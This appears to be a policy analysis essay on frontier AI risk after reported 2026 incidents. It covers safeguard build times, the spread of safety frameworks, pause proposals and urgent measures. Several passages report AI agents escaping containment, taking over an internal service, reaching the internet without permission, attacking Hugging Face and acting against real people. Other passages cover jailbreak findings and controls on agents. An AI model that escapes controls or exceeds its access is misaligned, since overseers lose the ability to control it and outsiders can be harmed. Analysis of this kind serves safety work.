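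The loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 show that models can get past their developers' boundaries, but they did little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, if as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers this as a worry, not a measured forecast, and it depends on AI continuing to improve as fast as it did in 2026.

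### How long do safeguards take to build?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how long it takes to build a whole safety system. The known times for individual pieces of work range from two days to more than a year.

| Work | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilds an internal service that its agents had taken over | 2 days | Agents reached the internet again a day after testing resumed |
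| OpenAI improves containment and monitoring before restarting its largest training run | About 6 weeks | A research model got limited internet access three weeks later |
| AISI tightens security around its hacking tests | 1 to 2 months | AISI resumed most tests, with more work to do |
| Anthropic delays its next model to protect weights and improve alignment | About 2 months planned | Not yet known |
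| Developers build the strongest misuse safeguards in FAR.AI's tests | More than a year | The safeguards held |

AISI has described its own repairs in some detail, so they are a useful guide to how long such work takes. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised to tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs tests and the environments they run in. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes by 1 October. Several AISI teams worked on them with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, so a start-up with two security engineers would probably need longer.

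OpenAI's experience suggests that quick repairs to safety systems leave gaps. Thorough repairs can slow model releases, and OpenAI said in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, that its new safety requirements were doing so.

Some defences improve quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. But AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and several hours is not much for a determined attacker. Attack methods are improving too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

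Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build, and a newcomer can match a leader's dangerous capability six months after the leader's model first shows it. If the newcomer starts building safeguards when the leader's model shows the capability, they will be six months late. If it waits until its own model has the capability, they will be 12 months late. To have them ready in time, it would have to start six months before the leader's model showed the capability.

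The delay is dangerous only if the company uses or releases the model before its safeguards are ready. A company could avoid that danger by waiting a year, but none of the 2026 pauses whose length is known lasted more than about six weeks, so it would be unwise to count on such a long wait.

The claim about building time therefore holds for a newcomer that has no safety team and won't delay its model. It is weaker for the leading companies, which can rebuild their containment in a few months, and for newcomers that can copy published designs. Protection against a leading state's spies probably takes the longest to set up, because it involves buildings, specialised hardware and staff vetting, but nobody seems to have published a tested estimate of how long.

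### Do newcomers and lawmakers copy the leaders?

Newer companies copy existing safety frameworks. Three companies had detailed frameworks in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025. In its first review, in August 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds. California then required large developers to write frameworks with such thresholds, and New York and Illinois followed.

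*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a growing international convergence on this approach and recommends that China require it too. Some Chinese organisations have already moved in that direction. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", beyond which the risk is unacceptable.

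Zhang and colleagues think that governments are reaching similar conclusions independently, so not all of this is copying. A company can copy a framework in a week without building any of the safety systems it describes.

Amodei (2026) describes one way responsible practices might spread between companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, but it is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion.

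thezvi objects that copying the leader does little good if the leader's own practice is "woefully inadequate". Weak practices may spread as well as good ones, including the leaders' retreat from promises to pause alone. That makes the leaders' current practice more important, because later companies may treat it as the normal standard.

### AISI's warning about development practices

On 12 October 2026, AISI said that rapid progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI set out the technical practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need, which address gaps during training and evaluation.

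AISI wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. The statement followed the British prime minister's commitment in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI's judgement deserves weight because it has three years' experience of testing frontier models and its own August incident happened during an evaluation.

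Most frameworks first focused on the risks of releasing a model. A company that follows AISI's advice needs its containment and monitoring ready before training reaches a dangerous stage, which brings the deadline forward by months.

American agencies published more specific advice four days later. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA listed ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They include:

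- giving agents only the access they need, and sending their connections through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations;
- building a way to stop an agent quickly;
- assuming that agents will often find and exploit wrong settings;
- assessing the risks before each training run or evaluation starts;
- running drills and using outside auditors.

The agencies also define an incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission. Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to treat this as an incident in its own right, even though nobody outside the company had been harmed.

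### The case for buying time

Developers can prepare by building safeguards faster or advancing capabilities more slowly. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for the means to slow capability development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures.

The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

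Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The US government could evidently already delay an individual model, but it had no agreed way to slow all the leading developers at the same time.

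Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

He says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models show many of the relevant problems. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

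The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. He also supports chip controls and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

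This last concern is serious if American developers stop for a year without an agreement, but much less serious if the delay is short or Chinese developers join it.

Anthropic has so far promised a delay much shorter than a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the company's first step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve later models' capabilities. Häggström, who thinks that developers should stop altogether, assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the year that Amodei says would make a difference, and the real delay would be shorter because other research would continue. Amodei calls the waiting period a small experiment.

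Stronger limits would take longer to prepare. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors. One example is a monthly limit of 1% on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. A single company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, which most people would probably find appalling. A bigger problem is that nobody can yet measure this risk well enough to enforce any such limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that its proposal needs more preparation time.

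### What if progress is slower?

Many forecasters expect AI to advance more slowly than Amodei does, and some think human-level systems are decades away. A company that shares their view might prefer to wait for better and cheaper safeguards.

Slower progress would not remove the hacking capabilities models already have or stop those capabilities from spreading. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, developers behind the frontier will be able to match Grok 4 with a small fraction of its compute within about four years, which leaves little time to build good security from scratch.

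The objection is much stronger against expensive preparation for capabilities that no model has yet. If such a capability is 15 years away, a facility built for it now may be obsolete before anyone needs it.

### The biology trial

The best direct evidence against urgency about biological weapons is a randomised trial with 153 people, which found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices in a biology laboratory. Models have beaten PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, so the trial suggests that a high score on a written test may be a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice.

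The trial found no significant help from AI, but it could have missed a real effect. If the organisers split the participants evenly, and 10% would succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial of this size would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The models tested are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

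By contrast, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that AISI found models helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. Both findings could be right, since help with one procedure may not be enough to get a novice through a long series of them.

The trial makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 were dangerous when used by novices. Some of the precautions that companies took that year may have been unnecessary. But good classifiers cost so little to run that they are worth having even if the danger is fairly unlikely. Justifying a year-long halt to development would require much better evidence.

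### Could early rules do harm?

Governments that act early may entrench bad practice, but waiting may leave the public exposed. A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others calls this an evidence dilemma. It warns that the choices California makes now will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

It is reasonable to worry about setting rules too early. California's definition of a critical safety incident had been in force for only about six months when Hugging Face was attacked, and it did not clearly cover the attack. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* warns that rules set in advance can be too prescriptive and harm innovation. It favors the White House accord's approach, in which companies choose their own auditors. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish companies that break public promises, which could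 give voluntary commitments some legal force.

But the dilemma applies mainly to detailed laws. A company can replace a poor classifier next month without asking a legislature, and it gains nothing by going without one in the meantime. Lawmakers can also reduce the problem by writing rules that produce evidence. A pass mark on a particular biology benchmark would soon be out of date, but a requirement to report near misses and keep reliable logs would remain useful and help lawmakers write better rules later.

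Waiting also does more harm when the technology is moving fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that needs three years to gather evidence and pass a law could end up regulating models that are no longer in use.

### Do heavy duties protect the biggest companies?

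Safety work has large fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. Strict safety requirements could therefore keep out competitors to the leading companies, which help write the standards.

Supporters of the state laws reply that most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups say these exemptions don't spare them the burden. For example, a large customer might require a small supplier to meet the same standards as OpenAI.

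Revenue exemptions also create a problem for safety, because they will cover many of the companies that reach dangerous capabilities later and with less money, and the argument for acting now is largely about those companies. Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do, so that a small company has few duties unless its model is dangerous. This would be fairer than a flat rule, but a small company with a dangerous model would still face the fixed costs.

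Public tools and test results would reduce those costs. The leading companies could publish their classifier designs and incident reports, and governments could publish reference scores. One of the better reasons to do this work early is that every company that arrives later can use it.

### Are better frameworks enough?

Some critics think improving the frameworks would not address the main problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and then proceed as if they had dealt with the total risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the article in a series that expresses its contributors' views, not necessarily the institute's.

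They want each developer to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests miss one, the chance that its safeguards are inadequate, and the risk that remains after all of that. Even small chances of failure add up. If the first three are 5%, 10% and 20%, and they are independent, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of the three failures has occurred.

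Other industries plan for what they may have missed. The article notes that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. It also notes that Anthropic promised in its original policy to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. No other framework reviewed in the article included such a promise, and Anthropic later removed its own.

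The review covers five policies published between December 2023 and March 2025, so parts of it are out of date. Anthropic now has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases. But the review's main complaint, that companies don't clearly say how much risk they would accept, still holds. SaferAI later found that all twelve companies scored poorly on this. Any figure for an unprecedented risk would be partly a guess, but outsiders could at least challenge it.

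Collman and colleagues also say that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at the current level of understanding, the most likely result is disaster. They consider this clear without a formal risk assessment, so readers who doubt it will need to look elsewhere for the argument. If they are right, no existing filter or sandbox would justify building it. A more impressive framework could even do harm by making companies and governments more willing to build it.

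Better safety systems would reduce the harm from today's models, and good monitoring would provide some of the evidence needed to decide when to stop. But a developer shouldn't treat these systems as proof that it is safe to continue.

### What is urgent on every view?

Some measures make sense now whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, either because current models already cause the problem or because nobody can fix the damage later:

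- **Containing and monitoring agents.** Models have already escaped from tests, and many of the basic controls are ordinary security practice.
- **Safeguards against hacking.** The capability exists and is spreading.
- **Reliable logs and incident reports.** A company can't recover records it never kept, and the records will help to show how fast the danger is growing.
- **Checks before releasing weights.** Nobody can recall a downloaded model. Filtering may not be enough: AISI reported in October that it worked well in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive further training.
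- **Money and authority to delay a release.** Founders can arrange these more easily before investors expect a launch.

Classifiers for biological weapons also belong on the list for any company that offers a highly capable model.

The case for other measures depends much more on fast AI progress. A coordinated slowdown of a year or two would delay medical and economic benefits, so it is justified mainly if critical capabilities are close. The same is true of strict limits on using AI to automate AI research. Protecting a model from a leading state's best spies is urgent for companies whose model weights are valuable enough for those spies to target, but not yet for most newcomers.

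Governments can develop the tools for a slowdown without deciding to slow down. If they need two years to develop ways to verify an agreement, and might need an agreement in 2029, they have to start by 2027, even if they think they will probably never use those tools.
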